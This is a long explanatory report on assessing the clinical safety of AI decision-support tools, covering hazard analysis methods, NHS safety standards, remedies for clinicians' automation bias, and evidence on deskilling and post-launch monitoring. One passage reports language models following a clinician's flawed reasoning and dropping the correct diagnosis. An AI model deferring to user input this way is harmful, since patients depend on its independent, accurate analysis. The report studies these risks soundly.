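Suppose the software usually takes two minutes per scan but 15 when many scans arrive together, and radiologists have learned not to wait for it. On a busy night, one of them opens a scan, finds no flag, looks through it quickly and signs the report. The flag appears ten minutes later, and nobody reopens the scan. The software was slow but working, the radiologist did what colleagues do every night, and the quick look would have been harmless on most scans. In FRAM, this is called functional resonance, which means that ordinary variations combine to produce an outcome out of proportion to any one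 of them.

A rule against skimming might fail because careful reading takes time the department may not have. If eight unflagged scans arrive each hour and reading each one carefully takes six extra minutes, the rule adds 48 minutes of work to every hour. The department would have to change its staffing, let reports run late or accept that radiologists will break the rule. An analyst who lists skimming as an individual's error may miss that the department depends on it to keep up.

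Clay-Williams and colleagues tried FRAM on two draft guidelines for intensive care. In Denmark, clinicians spent an hour and a half modelling a procedure for moving patients to a medical ward. The procedure's main purpose was to make patients and relatives feel secure, but none of the nine functions in the model served that purpose. Several functions also depended on a short-notice meeting between a doctor and a nurse from each department. The clinicians decided this meeting was unrealistic and looked for other solutions.

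In Australia, a researcher modelled a plan for managing demand for intensive care beds. The first model had 22 functions, many of which produced outputs that no other function used, and some intended steps were missing. After discussions with staff, the revised model had 20 functions, including the missing ones. The two cases show that FRAM can expose gaps in a procedure that looked ready for use. They are weaker evidence about safety, because finding a gap does not show that closing it helps patients.

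FRAM was also central to the SAM project. Sujan's "Muddling through in the intensive care unit" describes how staff there manage infusions. Before a new AI product is in use, though, there is no work-as-done with it to observe. A hospital can model how radiologists read scans now and ask what they would do if flags arrived late or proved false, but it will have to revisit the model once the product has been in use for a few months.

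### The hazard log and the safety case

In the English NHS, the results of any of these methods should be recorded in a hazard log, which describes each hazard, its possible clinical impact, the safeguards and the final assessment of risk. The clinical safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe for release. Two standards cover this work, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health IT and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. Each requires a clinical safety officer, who according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* must be a senior clinician with current professional registration and suitable training.

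The manufacturer gives its documents to the hospital, which assesses the risks of using the product in its own setting. In principle, this division of work suits the analysis of over-reliance, because the manufacturer knows the software's weak points and the hospital knows its own working conditions. But the manufacturer could list "radiologist reviews all scans" as a safeguard, and the hospital could copy it into its own log, without anyone measuring how well radiologists review the scans.

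A usable entry names a specific wrong outcome, the conditions that make it likely, the evidence for each safeguard and the person responsible for it. A weak entry might give the hazard as "user over-relies on AI", the safeguards as training and clinical responsibility, and the remaining risk as low, none of which anyone could test. The example uses the figures from the invented practice worklist described earlier.

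| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A signed report rules out an embolism that the scan shows |
| Cause | The software misses the clot, and the radiologist skims the scan because no flag appears |
| Conditions that make it likely | Long queue; blurred image or late dye; software still processing |
| Possible harm | Collapse or death from an untreated clot |
| Present safeguard and evidence | The radiologist's reading, which missed 40% of such clots in a test (95% confidence interval 28% to 54%) |
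| Present risk | About four wrong reports per 1,000 scans, one of them leading to serious harm |
| New safeguards and owners | A "not assessed" or "still processing" notice (manufacturer); fewer scans per shift (imaging manager) |
| Remaining risk | About two wrong reports per 1,000 scans if the radiologists' miss rate falls to 20%; repeat the test to confirm |
| Next review | After a software update, a change in staffing or a missed embolism |

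The safety case would then have to justify accepting two wrong reports per 1,000 scans, perhaps by comparing that figure with the number radiologists miss without the software.

NHS England's publications differ on how binding the clinical risk management standards are. *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* says that compliance is legally required and that developers' products must meet DCB0129 before NHS organisations can use them. It adds that makers of medical devices must also follow ISO 14971. However, *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a weaker duty than compliance, under which health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018.

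Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law. From 7 July 2025, a change to the Health and Social Care Act 2012 replaced "have regard to" with "must comply", and from 5 February 2026 another change allowed the duty to cover IT providers. NHS England expects future revisions of the two standards to use these powers, but the older duty to "have regard to" the standards still applies to the existing versions. Suppliers may still find the standards compulsory in practice because hospitals ask for the documents.

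The standards also provide little guidance on AI. In 11 focus groups that NHS England held between January and July 2025, manufacturers, care providers and safety officers identified AI governance as a critical gap and considered the current means of securing compliance insufficient. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

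NHS England's consultation may change the guidance on AI more than the requirements. In an optional part of the questionnaire, NHS England asked whether implementation guidance should extend to AI. It expects changes to the requirements to come mainly from a different part, which does not specifically mention AI. But in that part it does ask whether the safety documents need revision and whether requirements are missing, so respondents could have proposed a requirement to measure how well clinicians catch the software's errors.

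### Whether different teams find the same hazards

A hazard log can include only the hazards that a search finds, and different searches produce different lists. Shebl and colleagues' two FMEA teams overlooked the same common problem, and Hulme and colleagues' analysts did not reliably reproduce their own STPA results. STPA did better than FRAM in McCormack and colleagues' comparison, though only one analyst used each method. Using several methods on one problem, as the SAM project did, broadens the search but doesn't show which method finds the most hazards, especially if the same people use them all and carry ideas from one to the next.

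A hospital can get a rough idea of what it has missed by having two teams work separately. If one team lists n₁ hazards, the other lists n₂ and m appear on both lists, then:

estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose the teams list 30 and 24 hazards, with 18 in common. The estimated total is 40, and the teams have found 36 between them, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that the teams search independently. In practice, both teams will tend to miss hazards that are hard to think of, just as the software and the radiologist both tend to miss small clots. Choosing teams with different backgrounds reduces this problem. Using different methods also helps, but someone then has to judge whether "check incomplete" in a SHERPA and a late flag in a FRAM model describe the same hazard.

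Few hospitals have time for every method. For a product like the clot finder, a hospital could reasonably start by watching a night shift and sketching the work with FRAM, then use STPA or SHERPA on the reading itself. A bow-tie is a good way to present the result to managers, who need to see which safeguards depend on the same person.

| Method | What it needs | How it represents the clinician | What it tends to miss |
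|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | A map of who controls what and what feedback they receive | A controller who acts on beliefs that may be false | How often each scenario occurs |
| FMEA | A process map and a team to score each failure | A step that can fail, or a check that lowers the detectability score | Causes that affect several rows at once |
| Bow-tie | An agreed top event and knowledge of the safeguards | A safeguard that other factors can weaken | Shared weaknesses, unless the analyst looks for them; harm that bypasses the top event |
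| SHERPA | A step-by-step description of the task | Someone who carries out steps and can go wrong at each one | Errors of judgement, the reasons for an error, and work that the description leaves out |
| HAZOP and SHARD | A design that shows each flow of material or information | The recipient of a faulty output | Why the clinician accepts the output |
| FRAM | Observation of the work, or interviews with the people who do it | Someone who adapts to changing conditions | Which problems matter most, and how strong each safeguard is |

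## Safeguards against over-reliance and how well they work

Safety engineers choose safeguards in an order of preference. ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to make the design inherently safe if they can, then to add protective measures, and only then to rely on user information and training. Safeguards that depend less on someone's attention come first. A machine guard, for example, ranks above a warning sign because it protects even a tired operator who fails to read the sign or act on it.

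Few safeguards against over-reliance rank near the top of the hierarchy of risk controls, because a manufacturer can remove some wrong outputs but cannot control how the clinician responds to the rest.

| Remedy | Place in the order | How it should break the harm path |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the software, or stop using it where it often fails | Design | Fewer wrong outputs exist |
| Show a prediction in place of a recommendation | Design, but it works only through the clinician's judgement | The clinician has to work out what to do |
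| Withhold uncertain outputs | Protective measure | The clinician does not see many of the wrong outputs |
| Record one's own judgement first | Protective measure if the software enforces it, otherwise an instruction | The clinician searches before the output can affect the search |
| Second independent reader | Protective measure | Another person catches the error |
| Explanations, heat maps and displayed confidence | Information | The clinician sees which outputs to doubt |
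| Training and warnings | Information and training | The clinician knows that the software errs, and how |

A remedy's high rank doesn't prove that it works. Researchers have tested several of these remedies on clinicians, and most of the effects are small or come with a drawback.

### A prediction in place of a recommendation

Software can recommend a treatment, or it can predict outcomes and leave the decision to the doctor. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Adam and colleagues in which prescriptive advice biased decisions more than descriptive information did. The study's simulated model therefore predicted survival and side effects without recommending a treatment.

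Thirty-two physicians chose between two treatments for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They saw results from a simulated clinical trial, then an AI model's predictions for the individual patient. When the two conflicted, most physicians moved towards the treatment the predictions favoured, often before seeing any information about how the model was trained or validated.

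This result shows that a prediction can strongly sway a decision. A clot finder that displayed "90% probability of embolism" would probably have much the same effect as one that displayed a flag. But the result doesn't prove over-reliance, because some of the patients would not have qualified for the trial, and physicians could reasonably have given more weight to an individual prediction. The study also had no group that received recommendations, so the physicians might have changed their decisions even more if the model had recommended what to do.

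### Withholding uncertain outputs

If software can detect when its output is likely to be wrong, it can withhold that output and leave the case to the clinician. Much of the support for this approach comes from simulations, such as *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, which simulated the clinicians' decisions. Simulations often assume that clinicians who receive no output decide as they would have without any AI.

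*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see all of a model's predictions or to see a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The results below cover only the diagnoses on which the model was wrong or withheld its prediction.

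| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the incorrect predictions brought overtreatment back to its original level but did not reduce undertreatment. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the predictions still on the screen made those diseases come to mind more easily. Tiredness could also have contributed, since the cases without AI always came first, but it would not easily explain why only undertreatment persisted.

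A real product would probably do worse than the system in this study. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so they withheld every wrong one, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. Software that has to rely on its own uncertainty estimates will still show wrong predictions that it rates as high-confidence.

The result casts some doubt on the "not assessed" notice, which the STPA produced as a requirement for the clot finder. The notice is clearer than a blank space, but a radiologist may still find it reassuring. In the experiment, undertreatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support in practice and by only 2 points among those who had. Experience with decision support may therefore help, but the researchers did not test that difference statistically, and the experienced group also included more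 physicians.

### Judging before seeing the AI's output

Cognitive forcing measures make people think before they accept an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such measures on members of the public and analysed results from 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing conditions, participants saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button.

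| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong about a meal, participants still did far worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three forcing measures did not differ significantly.

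Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, ran a similar test with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output along with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before seeing it. On the findings that experts agree about most easily, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). The study was too small to establish differences of this size. If the differences are real, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong on more than a third of findings, and this AI was wrong on about 6%.

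Judging each image before seeing the AI's output took the radiologists no extra time, at about 190 seconds per image in both groups. One reason may be that they rarely reconsidered. After seeing the output, they changed only 70 of 10,560 findings, and they kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed.

Physicians working with a language model were more willing to revise their answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who answered first scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on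 the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Answering first took about a minute longer per case, which could also be due to chance.

The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors in its output. The trial therefore mostly measured how much good advice physicians lose by going first, and provides little evidence on how well going first protects them from bad advice.

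A language model that sees the clinician's answer may copy it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 published cases to eight models in 21 configurations. When they added a clinician's reasoning that left out the correct diagnosis, the models listed that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o listed it 29.8 points less often, while Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed. A hospital can avoid the problem by having the model analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer, and by hiding the model's result until the clinician has committed to an answer.

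The clot finder could go further and show an alert only when it found a clot that the finished report did not mention. A blank space would then not influence the first reading. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested advice that appeared only when the AI's answer differed from the participant's. When this advice appeared, participants kept correct answers 84% of the time and wrong answers 41% of the time. Overall performance did not differ significantly from performance with ordinary advice.

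The drawback for the clot finder is the number of alerts. Suppose, in line with earlier figures, that for every 1,000 scans an unaided radiologist correctly clears 40 of the 45 falsely flagged scans and misses 7 of the 90 clots that the software finds. The software would then raise 47 alerts, 40 of them wrong. That could easily lead to alert fatigue, which *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* describes as a weaker response to frequent, low-value alerts. The hospital would also have to stop moving flagged scans up the list, because their position shows the radiologist that the software flagged them.

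### A second independent reader

A second radiologist gives the most protection when they see neither the software's output nor the first report, but this takes a lot of time. In the earlier example, a radiologist who skims the 865 unflagged scans misses six of the ten clots in them. If a second radiologist spends ten minutes on each scan and finds half of those six, they find three clots in 144 hours, or one every 48 hours. If the first radiologist reads carefully instead, they find one more clot for about every 22 extra hours.

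A department with hours to spare should therefore restore the first reading before adding a second. A second reading makes more sense for the 100 blurred scans, which contain eight of the ten clots. The first radiologist would miss about five of those eight by skimming, and the second would find two or three of the missed clots in 17 hours.

A second reader can also help experienced doctors, which is a reason for caution about saving time by giving one only to junior doctors. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung, so experience had not been enough to keep them from missing these. The paper also argues that junior doctors have the most to gain from a correct alert and the most to lose from a wrong one.

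### Explanations and displayed confidence

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. If the colour falls on a rib instead of an artery, the radiologist has a reason to reject the flag. But if the AI mistakes a streak of dye for a clot, the heat map will probably highlight the streak, just as it would highlight a real clot.

In an earlier trial, in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points over the clinicians' baseline. It also reports that a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points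 and that explanations did not undo the harm.

Later studies give little reason to expect more from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The gain from the heat map was not statistically significant. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a non-clinical experiment in which explanations left accuracy at about 49% but raised participants' confidence from 3.61 to 3.81. If the same happens in a hospital, an explanation could make a clinician less likely to ask a colleague for help.

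Displaying the software's confidence is meant to direct clinicians' scrutiny to the outputs that most need it. It cannot do this when the software reports high confidence in a wrong output, and clinicians do not always act on low confidence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with a model that displayed its uncertainty, and they agreed with its wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw the AI's confidence when it was low did no better than those who saw only explanations.

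*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the later trial by Qazi's team, reports the most encouraging result. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI each assessed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a traffic light, based on the average rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who saw no cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

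The trial can't show which cue helped. The errors were also fairly easy for the traffic light to catch, because the researchers had inserted them and the other models had no particular reason to share them. When a model makes its own mistake, models trained on similar material may make the same one and rate it green. A physician could then over-rely on the traffic light. The overall score doesn't show how often a red or amber light led physicians to reject good advice.

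### Training and warnings

Training and warnings are the easiest remedies to add to a risk file, but there is little evidence that they work. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, physicians who had received AI training still did worse when given flawed advice, though the trial could not measure how much the training helped. Hussain and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that training does not reliably eliminate automation bias.

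Clinicians may not absorb information about a model's quality either. Physicians in Hussain and colleagues' study rated the model as more reliable after reading how its developers validated it, but most could not describe the validation afterwards. If the clot finder's manual warned that the tool performs badly on scans with late dye, radiologists might not absorb the warning, and they would also have to remember it during a night shift.

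Practice with wrong AI outputs seems more promising than a lecture. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* proposes simulations with deliberately wrong recommendations, and pausing to think whenever the AI's output conflicts with the patient's condition, but it does not test either idea. A general reminder to verify, as in Hagiwara and colleagues' guidelines, may be less effective than the radiotherapy checklist, which named specific things to look for.

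### When a remedy does more harm than good

Safeguards that make clinicians more sceptical of AI can also make them reject correct outputs, which many already do. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* studied doctors looking for signs of cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct AI suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Correct suggestions led them to correct their own mistakes in only about 8% of cases.

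Suppose that radiologists accept 40% of the clot finder's wrong outputs and reject 2% of its correct ones. A remedy halves the first figure to 20% and doubles the second to 4%. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, the share of scans that end in a wrong report is:

without the remedy = 0.40e + 0.02(1 − e)

with the remedy = 0.20e + 0.04(1 − e)

The two are equal when the error rate e is 1/11, or about 9.1%. Below that rate, the remedy causes more wrong reports than it prevents. The clot finder is wrong on 5.5% of scans, so the remedy would increase the number of wrong reports. But the clot finder is wrong much more often when it flags a scan than when it doesn't, and the table shows why this matters.

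| Output | Number per 1,000 scans | Share wrong | Wrong reports without the remedy | Wrong reports with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 135 | 33% | 19.8 | 12.6 |
| No flag | 865 | 1.2% | 21.1 | 36.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.5% | 40.9 | 48.8 |

If the hospital used the remedy only for flagged scans, the total number of wrong reports would fall to about 34. But this total counts every wrong report as equally harmful. For flagged scans, the remedy prevents nine false reports of embolism but causes about two more missed clots. For unflagged scans, it prevents two missed clots but causes 17 false reports. If a missed clot does three times as much harm as a false report, the remedy is worth using only for flagged scans. At six times the harm, it is not worth using for either group, and at ten times, it is worth using only for unflagged scans.

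The threshold also depends on how sceptical clinicians already are. If they rejected 10% of correct outputs before the remedy, and the remedy doubled that figure, it would do more good than harm only when the software was wrong more than a third of the time. An update that reduces the software's errors can therefore make a useful remedy harmful, so the hospital should repeat the calculation after each major update.

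### What a risk file may credit

*From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician who can judge an output also needs the authority and opportunity to overrule it. An analyst should confirm that clinicians have both before lowering the estimated risk in a risk file because of any safeguard that depends on them.

| Remedy | What the analyst may credit now | Evidence needed for more |
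|---|---|---|
| Better software, or narrower use | The measured fall in wrong outputs, without assuming an equal fall in harm | A test of how often clinicians miss the errors that remain |
| Prediction in place of a recommendation | Nothing | A randomised comparison of the two displays in the same product |
| Withholding uncertain outputs | Nothing for omission errors; for commission errors, only what a test of the product shows | A test that uses the product's own uncertainty and includes its confident errors |
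| Judging first | Nothing without a local test, since the clinical evidence is small and mixed | A test that counts both wrong outputs accepted and correct ones rejected |
| Second independent reader | The share of the first reader's misses that a second reader catches without seeing the AI's output | The same test at the pace of a normal shift |
| Explanations and displayed confidence | Nothing by default | A test with the software's real errors |
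| Training and warnings | Nothing on their own | Tests with known errors before training and several months after it |

"Nothing" means that the analyst should not lower the estimated risk because of the remedy. A hospital should still include the remedy, since a warning costs little and may help someone.

How well a remedy appears to work depends on the reference standard used to test it. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. Measured against labels from the same public database that had supplied the AI's training labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the AI. A panel of three radiology doctors then judged 23 of the images to be indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be due to chance.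 The panel members often disagreed, so their verdict is also uncertain. A hospital that tests a remedy should have several radiologists set the reference standard independently, and should report unclear scans separately.

The size of a test limits how much improvement an analyst can credit to a safeguard. In the invented practice worklist, radiologists missed 20 of the 50 clots that the software had missed, or 40%. Suppose that after the hospital adds a safeguard, they miss 12 of 50 similar clots, or 24%. The 95% confidence interval for this 16-point improvement runs from a 2-point deterioration to a 34-point improvement, so the analyst cannot yet credit the safeguard with any improvement. With 200 clots in each test and the same percentages, the interval would run from a 7-point to a 25-point improvement. A cautious analyst would credit the safeguard with 7 points and lower the miss rate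 in the risk file from 40% to 33%. If the software missed 10 clots per 1,000 scans, the expected number of wrong reports from this cause would then fall from 4 to 3.3 per 1,000 scans.

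## Skill loss, monitoring and incident reports after deployment

A test before launch measures how radiologists check software that is new to them. Over the next year, they may come to trust it, check it less, and lose practice at finding clots unaided. The manufacturer may also update the software, and staff may use it on patients the hazard analysis did not cover. The table gives invented figures for the clot-finding software over such a year, starting from 10 missed clots per 1,000 scans.

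| Month | What has changed | Share of the software's misses that radiologists also miss | Wrong reports of no embolism per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; radiologists read every unflagged scan carefully | 20% | 10 × 20% = 2 |
| 6 | They skim three unflagged scans in four, and miss 60% of the clots in those | 50% | 10 × 50% = 5 |
| 9 | Out of practice, they find fewer clots even when they look | 55% | 10 × 55% = 5.5 |
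| 12 | An update cuts the software's misses to eight, but those eight are harder to see | 65% | 8 × 65% = 5.2 |

In the first month, radiologists catch eight in ten of the clots that the software misses, but after a year they catch only about one in three. The manufacturer can correctly report that the new version misses 20% fewer clots, yet the hospital issues more than twice as many wrong reports as it did at the start. An FMEA would barely reflect the decline, because its detectability score would rise only from 9 to 10.

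The software's accuracy can also change without an update. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists shifts in the patient population, clinical practice, equipment and disease frequency as causes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* points out that when the manufacturer changes the model, evidence for the old version does not automatically support the new one. Evidence about the radiologist's check does not automatically carry over either, because the new version may miss different clots.

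New uses are harder to track because they may need no technical change. If ward doctors start to receive the clot finder's flags on their phones, some may give an anticoagulant before the radiologist, who is the main safeguard, has opened the scan. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes a language-model platform on which clinicians can write their own reusable tasks. An analysis made at launch could not have covered tasks written later. Staff ran 752 different tasks a total of 15,322 times, and two completed central review for organisation-wide use. The other 750 were not necessarily unsafe, since the platform keeps logs and the paper recommends matching the depth of review to a task's reach.

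### Colonoscopy before and after AI

A radiologist's unaided skill matters whenever the software misses a clot or stops working. The best-known evidence that AI may erode doctors' unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

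Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors still did some procedures without it. In procedures without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) in the three months before its introduction to 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

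The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 diagnostic procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for the procedure and had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

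The results with AI switched on are another reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before AI was introduced. Chance could explain the difference. However, Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points, so if exposure to AI had worsened only unaided work, the rate with AI should have been higher than the original rate. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors searched less thoroughly even with AI.

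The fall was also uneven. The five women doctors did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. Their rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups that start unusually high often move back towards the average by chance, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres with the highest initial rates.

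If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time to forget something after an average of 27 years in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors become less motivated and less focused when they work without AI, and they cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation", meaning that doctors spend less time practising the part of the task that AI does well and turn their attention to other parts. The remedy depends on the explanation, since practice restores a lost skill but does little for a doctor who has stopped paying attention.

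The consequences for patients are uncertain too. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per procedure in both periods (0.062 and 0.063). In their reply to the letters, Budzyń's team described the study as hypothesis-generating.

### Later studies of skill loss

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

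| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' final rate was almost the same as their first. They benefited from the AI while using it but showed no measurable gain or loss in skill afterwards, though some of them performed only 14 to 25 procedures in the last phase. The experienced doctors' rate did not change significantly at any point, but their result is still compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

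Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps under 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI mainly miss tiny growths, only the Polish measure would show it. That pattern would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas. A hospital considering the clot finder should give more weight to the Polish design, because the hospital's radiologists would keep using the software and need their own skill on the scans where it fails.

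Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found that their detection without AI did not decline. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study was retrospective and compared only six doctors.

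This evidence comes from a different task and does not justify entering a fixed rate of skill loss in a risk file, but it does justify measuring unaided performance. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend auditing work with and without AI separately, and scheduling periods of practice with the AI off. Vaishya and Vaish want the same for trainee surgeons, and point out that aviation authorities expect pilots to keep up their manual flying. For the clot finder, the hospital could hide the flags on one scan in ten until the radiologist has written a draft report, then reveal them before the report goes out. The radiologist gets practice and immediate feedback, the hospital gets a measure of unaided reading, and the patient still benefits from the flag. These scans would also have to keep their ordinary place in the queue, which would cause some delay for patients with a clot.

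### Override rates and reading times

An override is a decision that goes against the software's output. Many products can log overrides, and *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* says hospitals should monitor them, along with near misses and the burden of alerts. A falling override rate may mean that clinicians have stopped checking or that the software has improved. Suppose radiologists reject all 45 false flags among the clot finder's 135 flags, an override rate of 33%. An update then reduces the false flags to 25 out of 115. If radiologists reject all of those, the rate falls to 22%, even though they are checking as well as before.

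On an unflagged scan, an override means reporting a clot that the software did not mark. In the earlier figures, careful readers do this about eight times in 865 scans and skimmers about four times. These overrides relate directly to omission errors, but they are rare. A hospital would have to compare about 5,000 unflagged scans from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and a single radiologist might take years to read that many.

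Pooling everyone's scans gives an answer sooner but can hide where the problem is. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight with an example from radiology, warns of incomplete logs and of aggregate figures that mask clinically important errors. If radiologists miss 20% of the clots the software missed by day and 45% at night, and a fifth of these scans arrive at night, the department's average is 25%. This is close to the daytime figure and hides the fact that the night shift most needs help.

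A change in reading time appears sooner than a change in missed clots, and detecting it takes fewer scans. Suppose a careful reading of an unflagged scan takes ten minutes and a quick look takes four. If radiologists begin to skim three scans in four, the average falls from 10 minutes to 5.5, and the department can see this within weeks. But saving time is often the reason for buying the software, and a shorter reading is not necessarily a worse one. Recorded times also include minutes when a scan is open but nobody is looking at it, such as during a telephone call. The most useful comparison is between the same radiologist's times on unflagged scans before and after launch, at similar hours of the day. A large fall is a reason to test how many clots the radiologist misses, but does not by itself show that the radiologist is missing more.

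### How much staff edit the AI's contours

Radiotherapy departments can measure checking more directly, because staff correct the AI's organ outlines on screen and the computer can store both versions. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Guidance on auto-contouring in radiotherapy* (2024) makes detecting automation bias and changes in the software's performance main aims of monitoring after launch.

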